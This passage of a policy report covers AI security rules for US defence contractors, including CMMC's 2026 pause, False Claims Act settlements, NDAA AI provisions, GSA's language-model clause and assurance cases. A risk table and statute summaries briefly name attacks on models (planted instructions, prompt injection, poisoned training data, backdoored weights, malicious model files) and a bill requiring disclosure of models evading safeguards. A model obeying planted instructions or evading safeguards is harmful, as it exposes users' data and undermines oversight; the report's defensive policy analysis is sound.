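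If a contractor holds a model's weights and runs the model on its own machines, the vendor cannot withdraw it by closing an account or going bankrupt. But the contractor has to buy the hardware, protect the weights from theft and replace the model when someone discovers a flaw. If it downloads an open-weight model, it also takes on the risk of a hidden backdoor. Local control also does not protect against a government ban. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal even though Anthropic had no way to switch it off on Pentagon systems.

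Exit clauses cover the last months of a contract, and the federal purchasing clause on AI includes some. A contractor could require six months' notice, the return or deletion of its data, and help with moving to another model. Amodei repeatedly offered the Pentagon help with such a move. The drawback of a long exit period is that a vendor the contractor no longer trusts keeps handling its data. A private contract also cannot override a government order that takes effect immediately. A useful clause would therefore also specify who pays for the replacement if the government bans the product. Without such a clause, a machine shop will probably have to pay for it.

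## Checking how contractors protect production data: CMMC and its pause

A contractor that replaces Claude has to make sure the new tool is allowed to handle its drawings, and the Pentagon needs a way to check that it has. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's programme for checking how contractors protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). It was meant to change who checks compliance. For most contractors it added no new security requirements, because firms that handle CUI have had to follow NIST's standards since 2017.

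*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the Pentagon wanted CMMC. For eight years the government relied largely on contractors' own reports of whether they met its security standards. When the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors in 2022, all 10 were violating those standards.

### Levels, scores and phases

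CMMC has three levels, which depend on the information a firm handles.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public details of a federal contract | 15 basic safeguards | Self-assessment |
| 2 | CUI, such as the blade drawing | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | Self-assessment or outside assessment, depending on the contract |
| 3 | CUI in high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | The same 110, plus 24 more demanding ones | Government assessment |

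The 110 requirements fall into 14 groups. The largest, with 22 requirements, deals with who may use a system and what they may do there. Others cover logging, passwords, staff training, physical security and incident response. A firm must also write a system security plan, which describes each system that handles CUI, its connections to other systems and how it meets each requirement. The firm needs a plan to meet any requirement that it does not yet meet.

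Under the Pentagon's scoring method, a firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most unmet requirements, depending on their importance. If the machine shop fails four five-point requirements, three three-point ones and six one-point ones, it meets 97 of the 110 requirements but scores 110 − 20 − 9 − 6 = 75. CMMC requires at least 88 points for a conditional pass at Level 2, after which the firm has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements.

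In a self-assessment, the firm checks itself against the list and posts its score in the Supplier Performance Risk System, the database that also feeds DLA's screening tool. One of the firm's senior officials then affirms every year that it still complies. In an outside assessment, a company with CMMC accreditation reads the firm's policies and records, interviews employees and tests selected security measures. The certificate generally lasts three years.

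The Pentagon planned to introduce these checks in four phases:

- **Phase 1**, from 10 November 2025, brought self-assessments into new contracts.
- **Phase 2**, from 10 November 2026, would have required outside assessments of many firms that handle CUI.
- **Phase 3**, from November 2027, would have added the government's Level 3 assessments.
- **Phase 4**, from November 2028, would have extended CMMC to all covered contracts, including extensions of existing ones.

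### A drawing in an AI assistant

Suppose a machinist pastes the drawing of a new blade into an AI assistant that runs in an outside company's cloud and asks how best to clamp the blade for grinding. The consequences depend mostly on what the shop did beforehand.

If the shop has approved the assistant properly, the machinist has broken no rule. But the approval involves several steps:

1. **The information.** The shop establishes that the drawing is CUI, which puts the work at Level 2.
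2. **The provider.** The shop confirms that the cloud service meets the FedRAMP Moderate standard or its equivalent. The provider must also be able to help after an incident. In Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026), the law firm lists requirements for incident reporting, malware handling, evidence preservation, forensic analysis and damage assessment. A vendor that deletes all its records after a few days would make this difficult.
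3. **The companies behind the provider.** An assistant may pass each question to a model that another company hosts. The shop has to find out where the drawing actually goes, because an approved cloud does not help if the drawing continues to an unapproved one.
4. **The shop's own systems.** The shop adds the assistant to its system security plan, decides which employees may use it, and keeps records of who did.

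If the machinist used a free personal account, the drawing has gone to a provider that the shop never checked. The shop probably has to report this within 72 hours. It could also ask the provider to delete the drawing, but could not easily confirm the deletion. The shop's posted score may also be too high, since NIST SP 800-171 requires firms to control their employees' use of outside systems. An owner who knows this and still signs the yearly affirmation risks a fraud case.

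However, the shop may never find out. In a self-assessment, the owner may count the requirement as met because the shop has a written ban on public chatbots. An outside assessor would be more likely to notice the problem, because they could interview the machinist or test whether his computer can open a public chatbot.

### The ILC Dover settlement

A mistake can cost a contractor millions of dollars. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that the aerospace supplier ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace would pay $13 million in a settlement over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) calls it the department's largest recovery so far in a cybersecurity case under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

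Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that, from February 2023 to October 2024, the firm allegedly kept engineering, manufacturing and quality documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard. The firm also allegedly lacked system security plans for long periods, left out required controls, had no adequate plans for fixing the gaps, and failed to submit proper assessments. The allegations do not concern AI or a known breach.

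Outside consultants had told the firm in 2018 and again in 2024 that it lacked dozens of controls. According to the government, its scores would have been −59 and 21. Since no unmet requirement lowers the score by more than five points, a score of −59 means that at least 34 requirements were unmet.

ILC did not admit liability. Its parent company, Ingersoll Rand, said it learned of the matter after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and had fixed the problems by that October (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). The whistleblower, Philip Root, was ILC's former director of cybersecurity and will receive $2.35 million. He also alleged that the firm used standard Office 365 for email instead of the version for government work, but that allegation is not in the settlement.

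The same duty covers cloud AI tools, which process a drawing to answer a question and usually store it in the conversation history. If ILC's engineers had uploaded the same documents to an AI assistant without checking the provider, the government could have made the same allegation without having to show that the model had failed in any way or that anyone had stolen a file.

Small suppliers face such cases too. Swiss Automation, a machining business accused of poorly protecting drawings of parts it made for defence contractors, agreed to pay $421,234 (Justice Department, *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*). At the other end of the supply chain, Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September to pay $2,042,518 (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*, 2026).

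This kind of enforcement is slow and depends heavily on insiders to report violations. The alleged failures at ILC began in 2018, eight years before the settlement. Arnold & Porter counts 17 settled cases under the Justice Department's programme for cybersecurity fraud, 11 of them started by whistleblowers. A firm with 30 employees may have nobody who knows the rules well enough to notice a violation.

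### The pause

The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed high costs, a shortage of assessors and complicated timelines, which she said were "freezing critical suppliers out of the market" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*, 2026).

Pentagon offices may now require only self-assessments, at Level 1 or Level 2. According to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026), the July instructions already directed officials to remove requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts at the next suitable change. A purchasing memo of 3 September then directed contracting officers to remove the third-party requirements.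 The 110 security requirements, the posted scores, the yearly affirmations and the 72-hour reporting rule remain, and the government still carries out some assessments itself.

Some suppliers still have to meet their prime contractors' Phase 2 requirements despite the pause. In a summer survey by Redspin, a company that carries out CMMC assessments, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing these requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% were still deciding. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) also reports that 78.2% of respondents were continuing towards certification or already had it. Redspin's customers may be over-represented, but the finding about primes is plausible because a prime that has planned for certified suppliers has little reason to drop the requirement while the Pentagon might bring it back.

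### What the reform task force found

The Pentagon set up a task force to review CMMC within 60 days and asked contractors for comments. Davies said in September that it had received more than 1,100 responses, and that over half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. She added that people, not AI, were reading the 10,000 pages of feedback (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

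*CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, relays Federal News Network's reporting on internal summaries of 997 responses. Many respondents complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some also mentioned the cost of outside assessments. The feedback partly weakens the case for the pause, since most of these expenses come from requirements that are still in force.

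The quicker options the task force has outlined include marking CUI better, giving assessors more consistent guidance, and explaining more clearly which systems need protection. Other options include recognising work that firms have done under other security standards, changing the deadlines for fixing gaps, and moving to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form.

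None of these options had official approval by 30 October, and no decision appears to have become public by early December. Officials have also declined to rule out cancelling CMMC, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

### What an assessment costs

Figures for the cost of CMMC vary widely, mainly because they cover different things.

| Amount | Source | What it covers |
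|---|---|---|
| About $31,000 | Pentagon estimate | A small firm's payment to the assessor for a first Level 2 assessment |
| About $102,000 | Pentagon estimate | That payment, plus preparation, documents and staff time |
| Just under $200,000 | Quote to a five-person firm | Preparation, the assessor and any repairs needed to pass |
| Up to $594,000 | Small Business Administration estimate | All costs, including new systems |

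The quote, which comes to almost $40,000 per employee, went to SmartCert. The firm's chief executive, Lyndon Lattie, described it to a House subcommittee on 18 November, MeriTalk reported. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) gives the Small Business Administration's estimate, rounded to $600,000, as the possible cost of a third-party assessment. Most of that money would go on security measures that the firm should already have, so treating it all as the cost of an assessment is the confusion that CSIS warns about.

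The pause therefore saves an honest firm the cost of assessment but not the other costs of compliance. It saves much more for a firm that never intended to meet the requirements, because nobody from outside is likely to check.

Cost is still a barrier for newcomers. A firm may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete for its first contract, and a firm that sells at a fixed price can recover these costs only by charging more later. Loans or grants would address this directly. CSIS suggests 10-year loans that suppliers could repay through their contract rates, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have programmes that can help with the costs.

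There was also a real shortage of assessors. By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* supports the pause, although the company earns money from assessments, and agrees that the model does not scale to the more than 100,000 companies that need it. If 100,000 firms needed a new certificate every three years, each organisation would have to do about one assessment a day, or one every two days for half as many firms.

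### Point-in-time checks and the question of proof

Davies's second objection would apply even if assessments were free. "Compliance doesn't equal security", she said, because an assessment records a firm's position on one day while threats keep changing. She wants continuous checks. AI tools strengthen her point. A shop could pass in March, and an update in April could add an AI assistant to its planning software and send order data to a new cloud service, while the certificate remained valid for almost three more years.

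But a self-assessment is also a check at one point in time, so replacing outside assessments with self-assessments does not make the checks more continuous. The person doing a self-assessment also has more reason to be lenient. Continuous monitoring could automatically report problems such as unapproved cloud connections, but a small shop would need software and somebody to respond to the alerts.

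The assessors have asked the Pentagon how it will prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies conceded that this is "still something that we need to resolve for". The 2022 inspector general review and the ILC allegations suggest that contractors' own assurances are not enough. That leaves the government's own assessments, which cover only selected firms, and the threat of a fraud case.

Relying on that threat can also hurt careful firms. Cummings (2026) warns in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that self-assessment backed by the False Claims Act would expose even diligent universities to lawsuits. EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, wants legal protection for organisations that follow published guidance in good faith. This seems reasonable if the organisations have to document what they checked, but broad protection could remove much of the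 remaining pressure on firms that check very little.

The best compromise may be the narrower Phase 2, with outside assessments for firms that hold the most sensitive drawings and random government checks for the others. It would need far fewer assessors than the original plan, and careless firms would still run some risk of being caught. However, the Pentagon has to know which drawings are sensitive to choose the firms sensibly.

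### Unclear marking

Government offices are supposed to mark CUI, but many mark it inconsistently. At the November hearing, witnesses said this can lead firms to protect a whole package of documents when only a small part is sensitive. Lattie said the task force had concluded that clearer marking could do more than any other change to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

Prime contractors add to the problem. CSIS reports that they have increasingly imposed Level 2 on small subcontractors whose work does not currently require CUI, partly because the primes are unsure whether they will have to share some later.

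A shop that machines a turbine blade may send it to another firm for heat treatment, and that firm needs technical information from the drawing. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the machining company Win-Tech, told the subcommittee that drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted" without losing critical manufacturing details. If the heat treatment firm cannot meet Level 2, the shop may have to find another, and there may not be many.

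Lattie and another witness proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without storing them. An approved AI assistant inside such a workspace would also remove the machinist's main reason to use a public one. Giddens thought the workspaces could help but noted that machinists would still need some printed drawings, which they can photograph with a phone and upload.

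Poor marking also weakens automatic controls on AI tools. A company can set its software to stop employees from uploading files labelled CUI, but the software will let an unlabelled drawing through. If the Pentagon marks everything, the software will also block harmless files, and employees will look for ways around it.

### Factory equipment

Davies also complained that "nowhere in CMMC was there even mention" of how to make a manufacturing line resilient to cyberattacks. She said that protecting federal data does not necessarily keep a small manufacturer running. An attack that stops all of a shop's grinding machines could delay more engines than the theft of a file.

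Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* agrees that the programme does not cover this, but calls it more a decision about scope than a gap. Factory equipment counts as a "specialised asset" because assessors recognise that it cannot meet all 110 requirements. For example, a grinding machine may run on software that its maker stopped updating years ago. The shop must still describe the machine in its security plan and protect it in other ways, such as with locked doors and a separate network.

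The two descriptions are compatible, but Davies's objection matters more for AI on the factory floor. A separate network makes it harder to reach the machine, but the shop does not have to show that it can detect an altered grinding program or resume work after an attack. The blade inspection station would probably also count as a specialised asset. If so, an assessor might examine the office laptop more thoroughly than the computer whose model passes or rejects the blades.

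### The UK's certification

The UK has a similar scheme, Defence Cyber Certification, which its Ministry of Defence launched in 2025 with IASME, a company that also runs the government's basic Cyber Essentials scheme. It has four levels, from 0 to 3, based on a British defence standard. Independent certification bodies award the certificates, so the UK has kept the outside check that the Pentagon suspended.

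The scope also differs. A British certificate is meant to cover the organisation, so that a supplier can show it to several customers. A US firm can limit its CMMC assessment to the systems that handle or protect CUI, which is cheaper but may leave out much of the business.

### Which AI risks the requirements address

NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of information, so its requirements are most useful against leaks. They help against sabotage or breakdowns mainly when a measure that protects against leaks also protects against those.

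| Risk | What the 110 requirements contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An employee uploads a drawing to an unapproved assistant | Control over the use of outside systems | Photographs from a personal phone |
| An AI agent has more access than it needs | Least privilege | Whether the agent uses its permitted access sensibly |
| An agent's actions go unnoticed | Logs that link actions to individual users | Why the model acted as it did |
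| A document contains a planted instruction | A block on network traffic unless the firm has allowed it | Whether the model follows the instruction |
| A downloaded model file contains malware | Scans for malicious code and limits on software | A backdoor in the weights |
| Somebody poisons the training data | Limits on who can reach the shop's own CUI systems | Data that was poisoned before it arrived |
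| An inspection model misses cracks | Nothing directly | The model's accuracy |

Critics of CMMC sometimes underrate its controls on access and logging. The 110 requirements for contractors' own systems already include least privilege and a block on unlisted connections. These two controls could have prevented most of the leak that WIRED's sources allege.

The requirements protect much less against a bad model. The shop could store the photographer's 200 poisoned pictures on a well-protected server and train its model on them without violating any of the requirements.

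## AI security rules for contractors: Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act

Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy, to address some of the AI risks that NIST SP 800-171 does not cover. Section 1513 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. Almost a year later, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework.

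### What the framework must cover

The framework has to set standards for both cybersecurity and physical security. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, it must cover:

- risks to and from the Pentagon's own workforce, including insiders who misuse their access, and the training that staff need
- supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning
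- adversarial tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems or data
- everyday security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting
- commercial products for monitoring AI systems, which the Pentagon must evaluate.

This list covers most known attacks on models. A photographer who mislabels photos of cracked blades is a supply chain risk, and falsifying an engine's temperature readings is arguably tampering with an AI system. The list doesn't cover ordinary errors, so an inspection model that misses one crack in ten could satisfy the framework as long as nobody had interfered with it. It also omits the sudden loss of a vendor.

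The requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. The Pentagon has to give priority to the most capable AI systems, and the strictest requirements should offer protection similar to that of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and weapons. The strictest requirements will probably apply to the developers of leading models and have little effect on a company that sells blade-inspection software.

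### Which contractors it binds

The rules apply to "covered entities", which are firms that develop, deploy, store or host "covered" AI under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. Covered AI means an AI system that the Pentagon acquires, together with its source code, weights, training data, development methods and the software for testing its trustworthiness.

The law therefore does not cover AI that a contractor uses only for its own work. If a machine shop that makes blades for the Pentagon buys an AI inspection model for its factory, the Pentagon acquires the blades but not the model.

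Section 1513 is less clear about lower-tier suppliers. Suppose a software company sells the Pentagon a model that inspects blades, and hires another firm to photograph the blades and label the images. The photographs are covered because they are training data, but the firm that took them has no contract with the Pentagon. The department could require the software company to pass the security duties on to that firm, as it does with the 72-hour reporting rule, but Section 1513 does not explicitly require the department to do so. If the software company built its model from one that a university published online, the university has no contract with anyone in the chain, so the company would have to answer for the university's model.

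The duties must also fit the work. A firm that only hosts a model should face different requirements from one that trains it.

### How the Pentagon must weigh costs

The Pentagon must put the framework into the DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing rules, "or take other similar action". In doing so, it must weigh slower AI development and deployment against reduced security risks, considering the costs and benefits to the department, to national security and to American technological leadership. The list omits costs to contractors, so a small vendor's compliance costs count only indirectly, for instance if they drive the vendor out of the market.

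Comparing a delay with a risk is difficult. Suppose a security test would delay a maintenance model by two months, and the model would save depots 500 working hours a month. The depots would lose 1,000 hours of savings. If the test lowers the chance of successful sabotage from 3% to 1%, it is worth doing only if sabotage would waste more than 50,000 hours. The Pentagon can estimate the delay fairly well but would have to guess the other figures, so an official in a hurry could easily justify skipping the test.

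Officials are under pressure to adopt AI quickly. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, contrasts the balancing that Section 1513 requires with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January. In it, Hegseth declares that "speed wins" and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as intended. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its purchasing so that it could adopt the most advanced models rapidly. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress may have to push hard for a rigorous cost-benefit analysis, which seems likely.

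### Sections 1512 and 1533

Two neighbouring sections of the act also deal with AI security, but they mainly instruct the Pentagon about its own conduct.

Section 1512 required a department-wide policy for securing AI within 180 days. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the section lists several attacks that Section 1513 does not, including prompt injection and "model serialization attacks", in which a saved model file runs hidden code. It also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026, which must assess the risks from unauthorised AI software in the department. Such software would include a personal coding agent like the one in WIRED's account.

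Counterfeit parts, data poisoning and the extension of existing frameworks appear in Section 1513 of the statute, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists them under Section 1512. The difference matters to contractors because only Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for them.

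Section 1533 is about judging whether a model is suitable for its task. It creates a team of senior technology officials, who have until June 2027 to develop a standard way to assess models, including performance standards and testing procedures. A model that misses cracks would be a matter for this team. But the Pentagon must assess only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year in the department and are not solely for research or testing. If 40 inspectors at one depot used a model to clear blades for an entire fleet, it would not count as major. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

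### Which deadlines the Pentagon has met

| Section | Duty | Deadline | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | AI security policy | 16 June 2026 | No confirmation found |
| 1512 | Report to Congress | 31 August 2026 | No confirmation found |
| 1513 | Progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | No confirmation found |
| 1513 | Framework and contract rules | None | Apparently unpublished |
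| 1533 | Assessment team | 1 June 2026 | No confirmation found |
| 1533 | Assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Assessment of major systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

The Pentagon may have met these deadlines without public confirmation, since the update and the report go to congressional committees, which need not publish them. The Washington Examiner's August opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the Section 1512 report as still to come, but the article appeared about three weeks before the deadline. The Pentagon's August instruction on software refers to a separate guide on AI cybersecurity, which may or may not be the policy Congress ordered.

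Section 1513 appears to impose no duties on contractors for now, because there are no contract rules for them to follow.

### Building on a programme under reform

The statute requires the Pentagon to draw on NIST's 800 series of security publications and, as far as feasible, to implement the framework as an extension of existing programmes, including CMMC. When the statute became law, CMMC's outside assessments were due to begin within a year. The Pentagon has since suspended them, and a task force is reconsidering much of the programme.

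The underlying standard may change. In June, federal purchasing officials proposed a government-wide rule on CUI. According to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), the rule would require Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, whereas the Pentagon still holds contractors to Revision 2. The Pentagon might soon have to rewrite any AI requirements it tied to Revision 2.

CMMC also differs from Section 1513 in what it covers. It depends on the information a firm handles, and Holland & Knight's *CMMC Goes Live* explains that it exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. If a company trained a model entirely on public photographs and sold it to the Pentagon as an ordinary commercial product, Section 1513 would cover the model, but CMMC might not apply to the company.

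Compliance would also be harder to check. As long as CMMC relies mainly on self-assessments, a firm would have to judge the security of its own model. An owner can confirm that every employee has a separate login, but few owners could tell whether a set of training photographs contained poisoned examples.

There are still good reasons to extend the existing rules. An integrator that adapts models for military use will often handle CUI, so it should already have a security plan, access controls and logs. These can protect model weights from theft as well as they protect drawings, and a second set of rules for the same computers would mostly add paperwork.

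The case for separate rules is stronger for the model itself, because NIST SP 800-171 does little against poisoning and backdoors. A vendor may also replace its model several times while one CMMC certificate is valid. Separate rules could also arrive sooner. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act. It came into effect in November 2025, almost six years after that act became law. At the same pace, AI requirements would take effect in late 2031.

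Combining the existing requirements with a short contract clause seems best. The requirements could protect the computers where firms train and store models, and the clause could require the vendor to document the model's origins and security tests and to report significant changes. The Pentagon could write this clause without waiting for the CMMC task force.

### The General Services Administration's clause

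The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has already written a contract clause for language models. It published a first draft on 6 March 2026 and the final text, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September. The clause took effect for new solicitations on 19 October as a deviation from the normal purchasing rules, while formal rulemaking continues separately.

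Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies to GSA purchases when two conditions are met. A language model must be a material feature of the product, and government data must go directly into the model or come out of it. Vendors then have several duties:

- They must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model. If the model's developer withdraws it, they have five business days to pass on the notice.
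- They must report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until they have resolved it, and preserve evidence for 90 days.
- They may not use government data to train models for other customers or purposes without permission.
- They must let the government export its data in a standard format. At the end of the contract, they must normally delete the data, including any model weights that they fine-tuned for the government.

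Subcontractors that handle government data while developing or running the system must accept some of these duties. A vendor that rents its model from another company is still responsible for meeting the clause, so it needs a contract requiring the developer to report changes and incidents promptly.

The clause does not cover image classifiers, forecasting models, products in which a language model is only incidental, or certain systems that contractors use internally. The much broader March draft would have made contractors disclose every AI system they used in performing a contract and required those systems to come from the United States, according to Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026). Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA narrowed the clause after industry criticism.

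The narrower version is easier to comply with, but it gives the government no information about the AI its suppliers use. A disclosure requirement alone would have been fairly easy to meet, and it would have helped agencies find affected suppliers after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

### The Senate bill on large AI contractors

On 29 September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that a company would have to meet two tests to be covered:

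1. It has, or is seeking, Pentagon contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total.
2. It spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or it uses a model from a company that did.

An integrator with $150 million in contracts would therefore be covered if it used an OpenAI model, even if it had done no research of its own, but exempt if it used a university's model. A vendor with $40 million in contracts would be exempt whichever model it used.

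Covered companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would have to report acute national security risks within 72 hours. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that they would have seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. The Pentagon currently depends largely on developers to volunteer such information.

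A 72-hour deadline would not have sped up OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion, because the company took a week to notice that its agents were involved. The bill's disclosures about access and security measures might do more good, because the Pentagon could learn of a weakness from them before an incident.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and no further action appears to be public. It will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it or adds it to another law.

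### The 2027 defence act

Such an addition would most obviously go in the defence act for fiscal year 2027, but Congress has not finished that either. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that an attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier, and that the Senate had not taken up its own version by 17 November. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine says he expects the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". No final act appears to have been made public by early December.

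A proposal in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would cover unintended harm and near misses as well as attacks. The Pentagon could not penalise contractors or subcontractors at any tier solely for reporting in good faith. This might reduce the fear of losing contracts that discourages firms from disclosing problems.

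Another proposal in the same text aims to get AI systems onto the Pentagon's main AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The proposal includes adversarial testing and supply chain checks, but 30 days is very little time to find a backdoor in a large model. The text is a subcommittee version from May, so the bill the House passed may differ.

The Senate's version would order security standards for AI agents, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. These standards would fill a gap in the Pentagon's August instruction on software. The Senate's version would also create grants to help small businesses and firms new to defence work pay for CMMC Level 2 certification.

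### One product, two customers

Suppose an integrator builds an assistant on a commercial language model. The assistant reads photographs and repair manuals and advises whether a turbine blade is fit to use. A Pentagon depot buys it under a $40 million contract, and 600 mechanics use it. The machine shop subscribes to the commercial version to check new blades before shipping them.

| Rule | Machine shop | Integrator |
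|---|---|---|
| Clause on covered defence information | Applies if the shop gives the assistant controlled photographs or drawings | Applies if its work for the depot involves covered information |
| CMMC | Applies to the shop's systems that handle contract information or CUI | Applies to the integrator's systems on the same basis |
| Section 1513 | Does not apply, because the Pentagon did not acquire the shop's assistant | Will apply once the Pentagon writes the rules |
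| Section 1533 | Does not apply | The Pentagon must assess the depot's version, which has over 500 users |
| GSA clause | Does not apply | Applies if the depot buys through a covered GSA contract |
| S. 5601 | Would not apply | Would not apply, because the contract is below $100 million |

Both firms must also know which model the assistant uses. Section 1532 of the 2026 act bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* says the ban also applies to contractors. The shop may have to ask the integrator, since a commercial product does not always name its underlying model.

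The integrator must also comply with standard contract terms that the Pentagon issued in October to apply the administration's "unbiased AI" policy to language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that vendors must respond within 15 business days to a notice that an output may have broken the policy. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that overstating a model's accuracy, or implying that it was validated in conditions where it was not, can lead to a fraud case.

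Suppose the integrator replaces the underlying model with one that misses more small cracks. If the GSA clause applies, the depot gets 30 days' notice and can test the new version first. None of the AI rules in the table entitles the shop to the same warning, so it may ship cracked blades before anyone notices the change.

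## Building an assurance case for a defence AI system

An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about a system, such as the claim that an inspection model finds defects. A firm can follow all the security rules for contractors and still have no good evidence for that claim. Safety engineers used such cases for oil platforms and military aircraft long before anyone applied them to AI.

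An assurance case has three parts. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this model misses fewer than 1% of critical defects in these welds". The evidence is test results, inspections and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. A model's finding 99% of the defects in a set of test images supports a claim about next year's welds only if those welds resemble the ones in the images, so the argument has to explain why they will.

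### A framework from the Pentagon's AI office

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a non-binding proposal. Five of the seven people who wrote it worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life, as long as it operates within its defined scope. The definition excludes only unacceptable risks because no AI system is free of risk.

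A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders are confident enough in this claim and have accepted the case for it. Whether a system is assured therefore depends on who those stakeholders are, and a stricter group could reject the case on the same evidence.

The work has three phases:

1. **Prepare for assurance.** The team describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. It then writes the claims and decides what evidence would support them and how reviewers will accept the case. This produces the system's documentation, the claims and a strategy for supporting them.
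2. **Establish assurance.** The team assesses the system, fixes problems and checks the fixes, as many times as necessary. Assessments include audits, surveys and simulations as well as tests. The phase ends when the reviewers accept the case, and it produces an assured system, an approved assurance plan and the assurance cases themselves.
3. **Maintain assurance.** While the system is in use, the team monitors it, controls changes, deals with incidents and reassesses it. This should produce a current record of whether the case still holds. A bad finding can send the team back to an earlier phase.

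A team that settles the required evidence before testing cannot easily choose a pass mark that its model happens to reach.

Kapusta and colleagues want a single assurance case because separate reviews can each miss the same problem. In their example, a cybersecurity team looks for ordinary software flaws but never tests altered inputs, while a safety board approves a robot's mechanics without considering that a malicious sensor feed could steer it. They also expect a single case to save time because the team can reuse existing reports instead of repeating tests for each office. The time saving is plausible, but they report no trial of the process.

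The framework does not set an acceptable miss rate, specify which tests to run or assign responsibility. Kapusta and colleagues leave these decisions to each organisation and acknowledge that practical use requires more detail. The model assessment framework that Congress wants by June 2027 may supply some of that detail.

### Accountability under the UK's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is a directive for the ministry's staff. Its cover note describes much of it as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

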